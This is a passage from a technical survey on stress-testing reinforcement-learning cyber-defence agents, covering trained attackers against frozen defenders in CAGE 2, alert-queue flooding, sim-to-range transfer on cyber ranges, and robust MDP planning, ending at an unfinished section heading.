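In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (October 2026), Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos ran a test of this kind on two defenders trained under the original CAGE 2 rules. One, CardiffUni, is based on the competition's winning entry and uses a hand-written rule to choose between its B-line and Meander policies. The other is a CAGE 2 version of KEEP, the graph-based defender that appeared earlier in CAGE 4.

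The first new action is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine's services until the attacker stops the flood. It disrupts the machine and may distract the defender, but the attacker can't scan from a flooded machine or advance its attack there. The second is a stealthy exploit, which monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. It has no drawback for the attacker, and it replaces the ordinary exploit rather than adding a choice. The researchers tested the original rules, each change alone, and both together.

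They simplified the attacker's other choices. The attacker can look for new machines, do nothing, or pick a machine and use an action called ProgressAttack, which carries out the next step there: finding services, exploiting one, escalating to root access, or the final Impact. It can't choose machines it hasn't discovered. Hicks and colleagues recommend blocking invalid actions in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) found that a drone-defence policy learned about ten times faster when it could no longer aim at drones already out of action.

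The simplification has a drawback, because ProgressAttack seems to prevent the attacker from repeating a step that has already succeeded. Meijer's attacker, described earlier, distracted its defender by escalating again on a machine it already held. An attacker limited to ProgressAttack would miss that tactic, so even if it failed under the original rules, another attack those rules allow might still succeed.

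### Rewarding the attacker's progress

No script existed for the new actions, so the attacker had to learn how to use them. The usual CAGE 2 reward gives it little guidance, since most of the reward comes from an Impact at the end of a long sequence of moves. Potteiger and colleagues instead used a reward behaviour tree. A behaviour tree divides a task into parts and marks each as running, succeeded or failed, and a reward behaviour tree also pays the attacker as it completes them. Their tree has four stages:

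1. Flood at least three machines. The attacker earns a reward for each machine it starts to flood.
2. While holding privileged access to a user machine, find a server in the enterprise subnet and exploit it.
3. Do the same from the enterprise subnet to the operational server.
4. Carry out an Impact on the operational server, and keep repeating it.

The stages run in order, so the attacker gets no reward for spreading until it has flooded three machines. In the versions without flooding, the required number is zero, which removes the first stage. In the full method, the attacker's policy also receives the current stage as an input.

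Each attacker trained for 1.25 million steps against a frozen defender. The researchers trained four attackers of each kind, kept the one with the highest success rate and tested it for 1,000 episodes. They defined the success rate as the share of steps in an episode on which the attacker carried out an Impact on the operational server. The rate can't reach 1 because the attacker needs some steps to reach the server. An attacker that took 30 steps to reach it and carried out an Impact on each of the remaining 70 would score 0.70.

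| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni, usual reward | CardiffUni, tree | KEEP, usual reward | KEEP, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| With stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| With both | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

B-line and Meander scored 0 throughout.

### Two different failures

CardiffUni failed even under the original rules, where the trained attacker hit the server on 66% of steps, so this is an in-model failure. Neither script revealed it, and the attacker trained on the usual reward barely did, with a success rate of 0.03. (The usual reward follows the defender's score more closely than the tree does, so that attacker may have done damage that the success rate doesn't count.) The new actions made little difference, but a tester who ran only the version with both actions would have seen a success rate of 0.67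 and might have blamed them for an existing weakness. An out-of-model test should therefore always include the original rules as a condition.

KEEP is the clearer case of an out-of-model failure. No trained attacker hit the server under the original rules, but the tree-guided attacker succeeded on 43% of steps with flooding, 71% with stealth and 63% with both. Even under the original rules, the tree-guided attacker found a way to do more damage without reaching the server. KEEP lost 42.1 points to it, compared with 14.9 to B-line and 16.8 to Meander.

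Stealth did more for the attacker than flooding, and adding flooding to stealth reduced the success rate against KEEP from 0.71 to 0.63. An attacker with both actions could leave flooding off and do as well as before, so the lower rate means that training missed a better attack, not that flooding is useless to a stealthy attacker. The likely reason is the tree, which makes the attacker flood three machines before it earns anything else. Starting three floods takes three steps, or 0.03 of a 100-step episode, so lost time at the start explains less than half of the 0.08 drop. The floods may also have warned the defender or kept the attacker from using machines it needed.

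The same thing happened against CardiffUni, where adding flooding to the original rules lowered the rate from 0.66 to 0.61. The attacker trained on the usual reward could ignore flooding, and its success against CardiffUni rose from 0.07 with stealth alone to 0.24 with both stealth and flooding. A tester could learn more by varying the number of machines the tree requires, including zero, while keeping flooding available.

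The attackers rank differently by the defender's score. KEEP lost 757.5 points against stealth alone and 894.1 against both actions, even though the attacker with both hit the server less often. Restores and servers under the attacker's control reduce the score without adding to the success rate, and either could explain some of the difference. The usual scoring rule can't be used to work out how much, because it doesn't fit the flooding-only results. At 10 points per Impact, a success rate of 0.43 over 100 steps would lose the defender about 430 points, but KEEP lost only 392.4 in total. Success rates and scores from the extended simulator are therefore best compared separately.

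The full method's extra input, the current stage, mattered less than the reward. When both actions were available, the best attackers without the stage input had success rates of 0.60 against KEEP and 0.73 against CardiffUni, compared with 0.63 and 0.67 with it. The stage input did help attackers learn faster on average.

### How much of KEEP's loss was avoidable

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP in each version of the simulator against a mixture of three attackers that no longer learned: the tree-guided attacker, B-line and Meander. The retrained defender had the same actions and information as the frozen one, so it can serve as the reference defender.

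| Attacker's actions | Frozen KEEP | Retrained KEEP | Avoidable loss, at least | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | 6.2 | 0 |
| With flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | 371.1 | 0 |
| With stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | 702.3 | 0.08 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | 854.4 | 0 |

When the attacker had both new actions, the frozen defender scored about 878 points worse than its average against the two scripts. At least 854.4 of those points were avoidable, and at most about 24 were not. The new actions alone therefore don't account for the drop, even though the stealthy exploit usually goes unseen.

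The retrained KEEP completely stopped the attack that floods machines to distract the defender, using the same one action per step. This is the most surprising of the four results because the attack appears to target the defender's capacity. The frozen KEEP either set the wrong priorities or reacted badly to a kind of state it had never seen. Its score can't show which, but a log of the machines it restored and where the attacker was at the time would help.

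Retraining made KEEP slightly worse against the old scripts. Its loss against B-line rose from 14.9 points to between 17.8 and 24.9, depending on the version, and its loss against Meander rose from 16.8 to between 18.8 and 21.7. The largest increase, 10 points, equals the penalty for one successful Impact.

These figures measure avoidable loss against the particular attackers that beat the old KEEP. The repaired defender's score of −39.7 is against an attack it had practised against. The researchers didn't train a new attacker against the repaired defender, and such an attacker might do much more damage. Further rounds of attack are needed to test whether such repairs last.

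CardiffUni's loss is harder to divide into avoidable and unavoidable parts. The researchers didn't retrain it, because the hand-written rule that selects its policies doesn't fit their training method. KEEP did far better under the original rules, but each defender faced an attacker trained against it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Running KEEP against the attacker that beat CardiffUni would give a lower limit on CardiffUni's avoidable loss without any new training.

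### Flooding the alert queue

Flooding can also target the people or programs that investigate alerts. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes attackers who hide real attacks among large numbers of feints, meant only to use up the operators' attention. In the model, a feint is one more attacker action, which raises alerts without advancing the attack.

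A test of this kind needs a realistic limit on how many alerts the defender can investigate. In *SherAgent*'s (2026) user study, human analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert, and the systems studied produced hundreds of high-priority alerts per day even after filtering. One analyst working eight hours without a break could handle 24 to 48 alerts. Handling 200 alerts a day would require five to nine such analysts.

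Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, trained a policy to decide which alerts to investigate under a fixed budget. In their intrusion-detection experiment, ordinary traffic raised an average of 91,800 false alerts every half hour, and in one setting the defender could investigate 1,000 of them. The attacker could see all the alerts, knew the defender's policy, and had its own budget for attacks. An attack succeeded if the defender investigated none of the alerts the attack raised in that half hour.

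A simple calculation shows how feints could help the attacker in this setting. One of the attacks, a web attack, raises six alerts of a type that also has 1,600 false ones. If the defender spreads its 1,000 investigations evenly over the seven alert types, it checks 143 of this type and has about a 43% chance of catching the attack. If feints tripled this type's false alerts to 4,800, the chance would fall to about 17%.

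Tong and colleagues didn't test feints, since every action in their model is a real attack, but they did test an attacker with a different budget from the one the defender had trained for. They trained the defender for an attack budget of 120 and then gave the attacker 60 or 180. The defender's losses were only about 5% higher than those of a defender that knew the true budget. This difference, which directly measures avoidable loss, was below 10% in a second experiment on credit-card fraud.

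Their policy also lost about half as much as splitting the budget evenly. The fixed priorities built into the detection software did worse than the even split, because an attacker who knows a fixed order can choose attacks whose alerts the defender rarely reaches. A queue that handles alerts in order of arrival has a similar weakness.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) includes an example of a full alert queue from an audit of intrusion detectors. The researchers replayed detector scores from recorded attacks under a limit on the number of alerts. In one recording, earlier alerts filled a queue limited to ten, so both alerts that pointed to the attack were discarded, even though four of the five detectors agreed on them. Raising the limit recovered both. In another recording, a limit of ten kept alerts for both attack campaigns, while a limit of five missed both. The audit presents the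 first case as a counterexample, not an estimate of how often this happens. An attacker who knew the limit could try to fill the queue on purpose.

The audit also distinguishes extra work from evasion. Activity added to a malicious process can trigger its own alert, but that alert doesn't prove that the detector noticed the original attack. A tester who adds feints should therefore separately count the real attacks that the detector missed and those it found but the queue dropped. Better detection would help with the missed attacks, and more capacity or better prioritization would help with the dropped ones.

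Filtering alerts automatically helps stretch a fixed budget, but it can also discard alerts about real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had a language model close alerts that it judged harmless. False alerts fell from 32.7 a day to about 3, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected no longer had any alert in the analysts' queue. In one configuration, letting the model close an alert only when it was at least 90% confident and rated the risk below 0.9 recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

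A smaller model trained for this job did better on familiar attacks. It wrongly closed 26.9% of attack alerts after learning from labelled examples and 15.6% after further reinforcement learning, compared with 45.2% for the larger untrained model. The result reversed on attack types that the researchers had left out of training. They conclude that the benefits of learning from examples carried over to new attacks, but those of reinforcement learning did not. A reinforcement-learning filter that looks best against familiar attacks may therefore be a poor choice against new ones.

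### More incoming threats than defenders

Saturation is easy to measure in air and sea defence because a tester can count the interceptors and the incoming threats. In Palmas's simulator, four fixed weapons protect three zones from 50 drones, which is too many to stop. Over 500 episodes, a hand-written rule for choosing targets let through 52.1% of the possible damage, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning let through 40.7%. The same four weapons could therefore have prevented at least 11.4 percentage points of the damage that the rule let through. Every episode in training and testing had 50 drones, so we can't tell from these results how the learned policy would handle 60.

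In *Joint optimization of detection, task allocation, and path planning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated five boats that had to intercept 5, 10 or 15 intruders before any reached a protected area. The best learned method succeeded in 94%, 78% and 67% of trials respectively. The researchers show separate training curves for each number of intruders, so the decline is better evidence that the task became harder than that the defender was unprepared.

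The fall also looks steeper than it is, because missing one intruder counts as a failure and larger groups give the boats more chances to miss one. If the boats stopped each intruder independently with probability p, the success rate against n intruders would be pⁿ. The three results would then put p at about 98.8%, 97.5% and 97.4%. By this rough measure, the chance of missing a given intruder doubled between 5 and 10 intruders and then hardly changed.

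The policy mattered at every load. A simple rule that sent each boat after the nearest intruder it had detected succeeded in 56%, 33% and 22% of trials. Against 15 intruders, the heaviest load, the best learned method's success rate was 45 percentage points higher with the same five boats, which means much of the simple rule's failure was avoidable.

*HH-MAPPO* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests defenders against attackers that arrive more often than in training. In the simulation, a ground vehicle launches up to five defending drones with limited energy, while attacking drones keep arriving at random. The researchers trained the defenders with an average of one new attacker every ten steps, then raised the arrival rate by half without retraining. The defenders still intercepted 93.99% of the attackers, about the same as the 93.64% in the main experiment at the original rate.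 This is good evidence that the policy can handle a moderate increase, but the test didn't raise the rate far enough to find the policy's limit.

The same policy's interception rate fell sharply, to 31.28%, when the researchers doubled each side of the simulated space, making its volume eight times larger. They attribute the fall to the policy being fitted to the size of its training space. But a larger space also means longer flights on limited energy, which could make even the best policy fail. Training a second set of defenders in the larger space would show how much of the fall was avoidable.

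## Repeating the test on emulated and real networks

Nearly all the tests described so far were run in simulators, so a fault in a simulator could have distorted both the attack and the defence. To find such faults, a tester can run the same frozen defender against the same attackers on a network of real software.

### Simulators, emulations and cyber ranges

A simulator decides whether a break-in succeeds by comparing a random number with a set success rate, and if it succeeds, marks the machine as compromised. An emulation runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers, which are lighter packages that share one operating system. The attacker launches a working exploit against a real server, and an ordinary intrusion-detection program raises the alerts.

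An emulation that copies one particular network is often called a digital twin. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) suggests building one for a cloud system by taking snapshots of its components and deploying them in a private cloud. A cyber range is a facility for running emulated networks, usually for training exercises. It has tools that launch attacks, imitate office workers and record what happens.

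Several of a simulator's assumptions no longer hold when the test runs on real software. Actions take time and sometimes fail. Alerts can arrive late or come from harmless programs. The next state depends on what the software does, rather than on transition probabilities stored in a file. On a cyber range, the attacker and the users may also act on their own schedules instead of waiting for a turn.

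A defender moved from a simulator to an emulated or real network can still be limited to fixed time steps. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Using real software narrows the virtualisation gap but leaves the designers' modelling choices in place. If the defender reads one list of alerts and gives one order per step in the simulator, it will do the same on the new network.

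There is no standard test for whether an emulation is realistic enough. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), which studies attack programs moved between environments, notes that there is no agreed quantitative measure of fidelity and that a faithful replica of every target network would be too expensive. The tester therefore has to find out which differences between the emulation and the real network affect the defender being tested.

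### Carrying a frozen defender across

A full comparison has six steps:

1. Run the emulated or real network with and without attacks. Record the alerts in each state, the delay between each order and its effect, and how often orders fail.
2. Fit the simulator to these measurements, for example by drawing simulated alerts from the recorded ones.
3. Train the defender in the simulator and freeze it.
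4. Connect it to the network through software that turns alerts into the defender's usual inputs and its choices into commands. Test this software separately, because a mistake in it can look like a bad policy.
5. Run the same attackers from the same starting state in both environments.
6. Compare the logs step by step to find where the two environments part.

The total scores show only that a gap exists. To locate it, let V̂(s) be the average remaining score that the simulator predicts for the frozen policy from state s, where s includes the time left and anything the defender remembers. For each step on the real network, with reward r and next state s', calculate

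δ = r + V̂(s') − V̂(s)

If the simulator is right, δ averages zero at every step. Over a whole episode without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the δs add up to the actual score minus the score the simulator predicted at the start. Each δ is therefore one step's share of that difference.

For example, suppose the simulator predicts that the defender will lose 20 more points, 5 from shutting down a server and 15 afterward. On the real network, the defender orders the shutdown and loses the 5 points, but the order fails, the attacker keeps the server, and the predicted remaining loss is 22. Then δ = −5 − 22 + 20 = −7, so this step accounts for 7 points of the gap. One negative value could be due to chance, but a negative average over many shutdowns would suggest a fault in how the simulator models them. The method requires a record of the attacker's true progress, which a range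 can keep but a production network usually can't.

*ARENA* (2026), a design for testing language-model defenders, separates the attacker, the network, the software that runs the defender, and the verification of its policy, so that a tester can change one without changing the others.

### Fitting a simulator to an emulation

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, developed much of this procedure. Their 2022 paper, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, uses its simplest version. They measured alerts and login attempts over 11,000 steps in an emulated network and used the measurements to set up a simulator. They trained and evaluated the defender only in the simulator, so the emulation made the training more realistic but didn't test the trained defender.

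*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) also tested its trained defenders in the emulation, which reproduced 31 components of a company network. The defender decided when to take up to three increasingly disruptive actions: revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious addresses, and cutting off all outside traffic. At each simulated step, the program drew alerts and login attempts from the distribution measured for the current state. The measurements covered 21,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about 175 hours.

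The defenders scored slightly better in the simulator than in the emulation, but the curves were close. The evaluation used 500 simulated episodes and only five emulated ones. In each training run, simulation and training took about 4 hours, while the emulated tests took about 12. If a defender stopped the attack in all five emulated episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 0.6% if it stopped the attack in all 500 simulated episodes.

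The close match is also less surprising because the simulator's alerts came from the same emulation and scripted attackers. It shows that the fit kept most of what mattered to these defenders, but not how they would fare against an attacker whose alerts look different. The simulator also draws each step's alerts separately, so it loses any pattern that lasts several steps, such as a long burst of activity from one user.

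Later versions had a more capable attacker and a larger network. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) let the attacker learn when to start and stop an intrusion. They used 23,000 steps to fit two smooth alert distributions, one for normal operation and one for an intrusion. The attacker's individual commands were still random, so it couldn't learn to choose quiet ones, and the simulator wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

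Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, used a digital twin with 64 nodes and again found almost the same performance in both environments. For safety reasons, they didn't test the defender on the infrastructure the twin represented, but they say the match gives them confidence in how it would perform there. That confidence depends on how closely the twin resembles the infrastructure, which the comparison didn't measure. *CSLE* (2026), which describes a platform for this kind of work, also reports a small performance gap and attributes it to differences such as network delays, background processes and unmodelled behaviour.

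Transfer was less successful in an early CybORG experiment cited in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), where policies trained in the simulator succeeded 66% of the time in the matching emulation.

### Incident response on a cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) tested defenders whose training model was fitted less closely to the test range. The test used 37 virtual machines on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range. An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break into the network from a machine it already controlled. In its "Guided" setting, Lore ignored machines that weren't on the fastest path to a payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available.

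Every 30 seconds, the defender received new alerts and could power off one machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. It lost points for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine it had disabled, with larger penalties for more important machines. Some episodes included simulated staff who sent email, opened files and connected to other computers.

The researchers compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a hand-written rule that responded to every alert on a machine. The other two were learned policies built on a graph neural network, one trained with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. Each learned policy trained for 2 million steps in a simulator, which would have taken almost two years on the range at 30 seconds per step. The range test had 134 episodes, about 30 for each type of defender. Five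 people with experience in log analysis also tried the task, with simulated staff present.

| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Trained with imperfect alerts | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
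| People | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

The policy trained with perfect alerts scored worse than doing nothing in all four conditions. It was good at stopping the attacker. Against the Exploratory attacker with staff present, it cut attack damage from 10,875 points to 1,815, but it lost another 12,456 by disabling machines. According to the study's summary, the learned defenders beat the hand-written rule, but only the one trained with imperfect alerts did.

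The range produced many more false alerts than either policy had trained with. In episodes without an attacker, each type of attack signal appeared in 1.7% of steps on average, or 3.3% with staff present. At 3.3%, one type of signal gives about eight false alarms in a two-hour episode, compared with 2.4 at the 1% rate used in training. Testing in the simulator at the measured rates might have exposed this problem before anyone booked time on the range.

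Against the Guided attacker with staff present, the better learned policy lost 5,812 points, while doing nothing lost 2,883. At least 2,929 points of its loss were avoidable, because any defender can choose to do nothing. Damage from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much before this policy scored better than doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, the policy did better than doing nothing on average, but its results varied widely. With about eight episodes in each condition, its lead was less than two standard errors both with and without staff.

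The people did much better against the Exploratory attacker, mainly because they rarely reacted to false alerts. But only two of them faced it, and they could read the original alerts, while the automated defenders received a simplified version. Their results suggest much of the policies' loss was avoidable, but some of the difference may come from the extra information.

### Faults that only a running network revealed

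Nyberg and colleagues also describe what went wrong while they ran the experiments. Many of these problems involved assumptions that a tester might not think to list:

- Some orders to disable a machine never took effect, for example because the queue for commands was full. The defender had assumed that every order worked.
- In an early version, cutting off a machine also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there.
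- Simulated staff could turn machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed this ability, although real staff might do the same.
- The attacker's starting machine had no monitoring software because of a mistake. The defender couldn't remove the attacker, as it could in training.
- One type of attack signal never reached the defender because of another mistake, so its rate of missed alerts was 100% instead of the 0% or 1% used in training.

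For several rounds, a fault in Lore also weakened the attacks, and the researchers thought the defenders were blocking them. They discovered the mistake only when they ran the defender that does nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore worked. Because a range can have faults too, a good score there needs the same simple controls as one in a simulator.

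Some assumptions remained. The defender could still give only one order per 30-second check, however much had happened since the last check. Lore and the staff were automated, and the researchers chose which alerts counted as attack signals using a week of data from the same attacker and network. A different attacker might set off alerts that they didn't count. Removing up to three machines from the network in some episodes made no significant difference, but those machines were not on the Guided attacker's route.

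### Training on the testbed itself

In a November 2026 study, Du and Kiekintveld train the defender directly on an emulated network, so they don't have to transfer it from a simulator. They call this an "operational network", although it has no real staff or intruders. It has eight machines running real services with four kinds of known weakness, and automated users that browse, log in, query databases and transfer files.

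The defender checks the network every five seconds. It can isolate or reboot a machine, increase monitoring, place a decoy or do nothing. An episode has 100 steps and lasts about eight minutes. Of the two scripted attackers, "Avoidant" leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while "Enticed" accepts some suspicious signs if the target looks valuable.

FOE-Dreamer trained on eight copies of the network for three days. Restoring the machines after each episode took between 35 and 90 seconds, which limited training to fewer than 3,900 episodes, or 390,000 steps, compared with KEEP's 250 million steps in CAGE 4. To learn from so little experience, FOE-Dreamer builds a world model, a neural network that predicts how the computer network will respond, and practices mostly on those predictions. The world model separates the effects of the defender's actions from ordinary user activity. Another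 part of the system learns to predict the attacker's next move.

| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without its two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

These are averages over five training runs for each learned method. Rainbow and IQN are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms without a world model, and they had the same three days on the same testbed. FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as either. It still did better than Rainbow without its two additions, separate user activity and attacker prediction, so the basic world model accounts for 24 of the 54 points gained over Rainbow against Avoidant.

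This is good evidence that a defender can learn useful behaviour from a few thousand episodes on running software. But the study doesn't include a defender trained in a simulator and moved to the testbed, so it can't show whether training on the testbed works better. FOE-Dreamer also received a record of the attacker's actions and targets during training, which a real intruder wouldn't provide, though it didn't need this record once trained.

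The defender did learn about delays from the testbed. Isolating a machine took less than a second, while a reboot took two to six seconds and could still be running at the next decision. The defender learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally useful. It would have no reason to do so in a simulator where both actions take effect instantly.

The test kept several important assumptions from training. Each side still took one action per step, so the test didn't cover an attacker who strikes several machines between checks. The attackers were the two used in training, so the results support only the narrowest claim about robustness. Du and Kiekintveld also leave attackers that adapt to the defender, larger networks and production use for future work.

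### Dividing the work between simulator and range

A range can expose a common weakness in a few episodes, but it is poorly suited to finding rare ones. If a weakness appears in 1% of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once is only 26% in 30 episodes, but above 99% in 500. Training an attacker on a range is even harder, since Trident's 1.2 million training steps would take more than a year on one network with 30-second steps. Eight copies of the network with five-second steps could complete them in about nine days, plus the time for resets.

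The tester can therefore search for attacks in the simulator and test only the most important ones on the range. If an attack found in the simulator works repeatedly on the range, the weakness is real on that network. If it fails there, the simulator may have been wrong or the tester may have translated the attack badly. The step-by-step comparison can help show which. The tester can then update the simulator with measurements from the range, such as false-alert rates and failed orders, and search again.

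A simulator test with a thorough search can support a claim about many attackers, if the simulator's rules are correct. A range test can support a claim about one defender, including the software that connects it to the network, under the attacks and conditions tried. If the defender completed thirty episodes without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions would be below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

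Neither test shows how often the defender would disrupt work on a production network with real staff. The network's owner could start by recording the defender's orders without carrying them out, to see how often ordinary activity provokes a response and what the response would be. Since the orders would never take effect, the recording couldn't show what would happen next.

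## Planning for a range of possible models

When a test on a cyber range measures a false-alert rate that differs from the simulator's, the designer can correct the simulator's rate and train again, but the corrected rate is also an estimate. A more cautious designer can plan for every rate that seems plausible and choose the policy whose worst result across those rates is best. Robust MDPs are the standard way to formalize this.

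### Passive or active defence

Suppose a company has to choose between passive monitoring and active defence for one month, and p is the chance of a breach. Under passive monitoring, the company loses 50 points if there is a breach, so its expected loss is 50p. Under active defence, it always loses 8 points to running the defence, but this reduces the loss from a breach to 10 points, so its expected loss is 8 + 10p.

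| Chance of a breach | Passive monitoring | Active defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 14 |

A planner who trusts an estimate of p = 0.1 chooses passive monitoring. If the planner knows only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.3, passive monitoring could lose up to 15 points and active defence up to 11, so active defence has the smaller worst-case loss. Both losses rise with p, so the worst case depends only on the top of the range, and active defence becomes the better choice when the top passes 0.2.

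If the true value is 0.6, active defence loses 14 points, more than the guaranteed maximum of 11. It still loses fewer points than the alternative, but the calculation over the range did not guarantee this.

### The robust Bellman equation

In a full MDP, the range becomes an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition function the planner considers possible. If R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π under transition function P, the planner solves

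max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The planner chooses a policy as if playing against an imaginary adversary, who then picks the possible model in which that policy does worst. That model may reflect a real attacker's habits, but it may also reflect an unreliable alarm or a repair that often fails.

If the set allows a separate range P(s, a) for each state and action, the best guaranteed value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

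V(s) = max_a min_{p in P(s,a)} [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s') V(s')]

For each action, the adversary shifts as much probability as the set allows towards the worst next states. The planner then chooses the action with the best worst-case value. In the company's case, the adversary raises p to 0.3 for both actions, which gives values of −15 and −11, so the planner chooses the action worth −11. Over many steps, V(s') must also account for the adversary's later choices. To compute V, a computer can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it to 1% of its starting size.

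### Rectangular sets

A set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions in each state without affecting its options in other states. The equation above uses the stricter (s, a)-rectangular form, in which the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent.

Rectangularity makes it practical to find the worst case for a frozen defender. Because the defender's policy is fixed, only the adversary makes choices, as when a tester trains an attacker against a frozen defender. The adversary's "actions" in a state are the probability distributions that the set allows there. It can choose them separately for each state, so its problem is an ordinary MDP that standard methods can solve.

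Without rectangularity, even this evaluation can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this with the old puzzle of deciding whether N towns joined by one-way roads have a round tour that visits each town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the defender has only one action. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road out of a town, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1. The defender earns a point whenever it is in the starting town, so the adversary tries to make visits there rare. The condition on incoming roads keeps the average time between visits at N steps or less, so the defender's return can't fall below 1/(1 − γᴺ), and it reaches that value only if a complete tour exists. Anyone who could always find the worst case could therefore solve the puzzle.

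A short list of simulators makes it easier to evaluate a frozen defender, because a tester can run it in each one and take the worst score. But finding a policy close to the best one for a finite list can be NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. A common training method repeatedly improves the policy against whichever model is currently worst. In their example with three states and two models, this method stays near a policy with a cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. A designer who trains against the worst simulator on a list should therefore try several starting policies.

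### Why rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

The drawback of this convenience is that the adversary can choose the worst case for every part of the model at once. Suppose the company has an office network and a factory network, and chooses a defence for each. The attacker has one team, so the two breach chances can add up to at most 0.3. A rectangular set can't represent that shared limit, and the smallest one that covers all the possibilities allows both chances to be 0.3 at the same time.

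| Defence | Worst cost with the shared limit | Worst cost with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Passive on both | 15 | 30 |
| Active on one | 23 | 26 |
| Active on both | 19 | 22 |

The rectangular planner pays for active defence on both networks, although passive monitoring on both has the best worst case that can really happen.

The problem can grow quickly with the number of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a realistic set to a ball and the smallest rectangular set around it to a box. The corners of the box are models in which every number is badly wrong at the same time. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box. These percentages don't measure how likely the models in the corners are. Independent measurement errors rarely all point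 the same way, but an attacker who studies the network may find several of its weaknesses together.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the general hardness proof doesn't apply to ball-shaped sets, and propose a way to evaluate policies over them. This removes one known obstacle but doesn't by itself prove that large cases are easy.

A compromise is to give the adversary a limited budget in each state, shared among the defender's actions. It can then make either restoring a machine or isolating it unreliable, but not both to the full extent. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) write in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that ambiguity sets of this kind typically lead to better policies, for example when the set comes from data. The best policy may have to randomise, because the adversary knows the probabilities of the defender's actions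 but not which one it will take. Their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. A simulator like CAGE 2 is too large to solve exactly even as an ordinary MDP, so these exact guarantees are available only for much smaller models.

### What the guarantee covers

A robust guarantee holds for the states, defender actions and rewards in the model, and for the transition functions in the set. It doesn't cover an attacker action that the model lacks, unless the set happens to include the action's effects. In the four-machine network, suppose the set includes different success rates for a strike but no transition function in which two machines can fall in one step. Policy A, which restores workstations first, and policy B, which restores the server first, then have the same guarantee. If the set also allows a 1% chance of an extra strike on the server, it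 includes the case in which A lost about 372 points and B about 48, so robust planning would reject A.

That works because the model already has a state for "server and workstation both compromised". It has no state for a machine whose services are flooded, so no choice of transition probabilities could represent a flooding attack. And if the model has no action for blocking traffic, we can't tell from the guarantee how much blocking might help.

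### Choosing the set from test results

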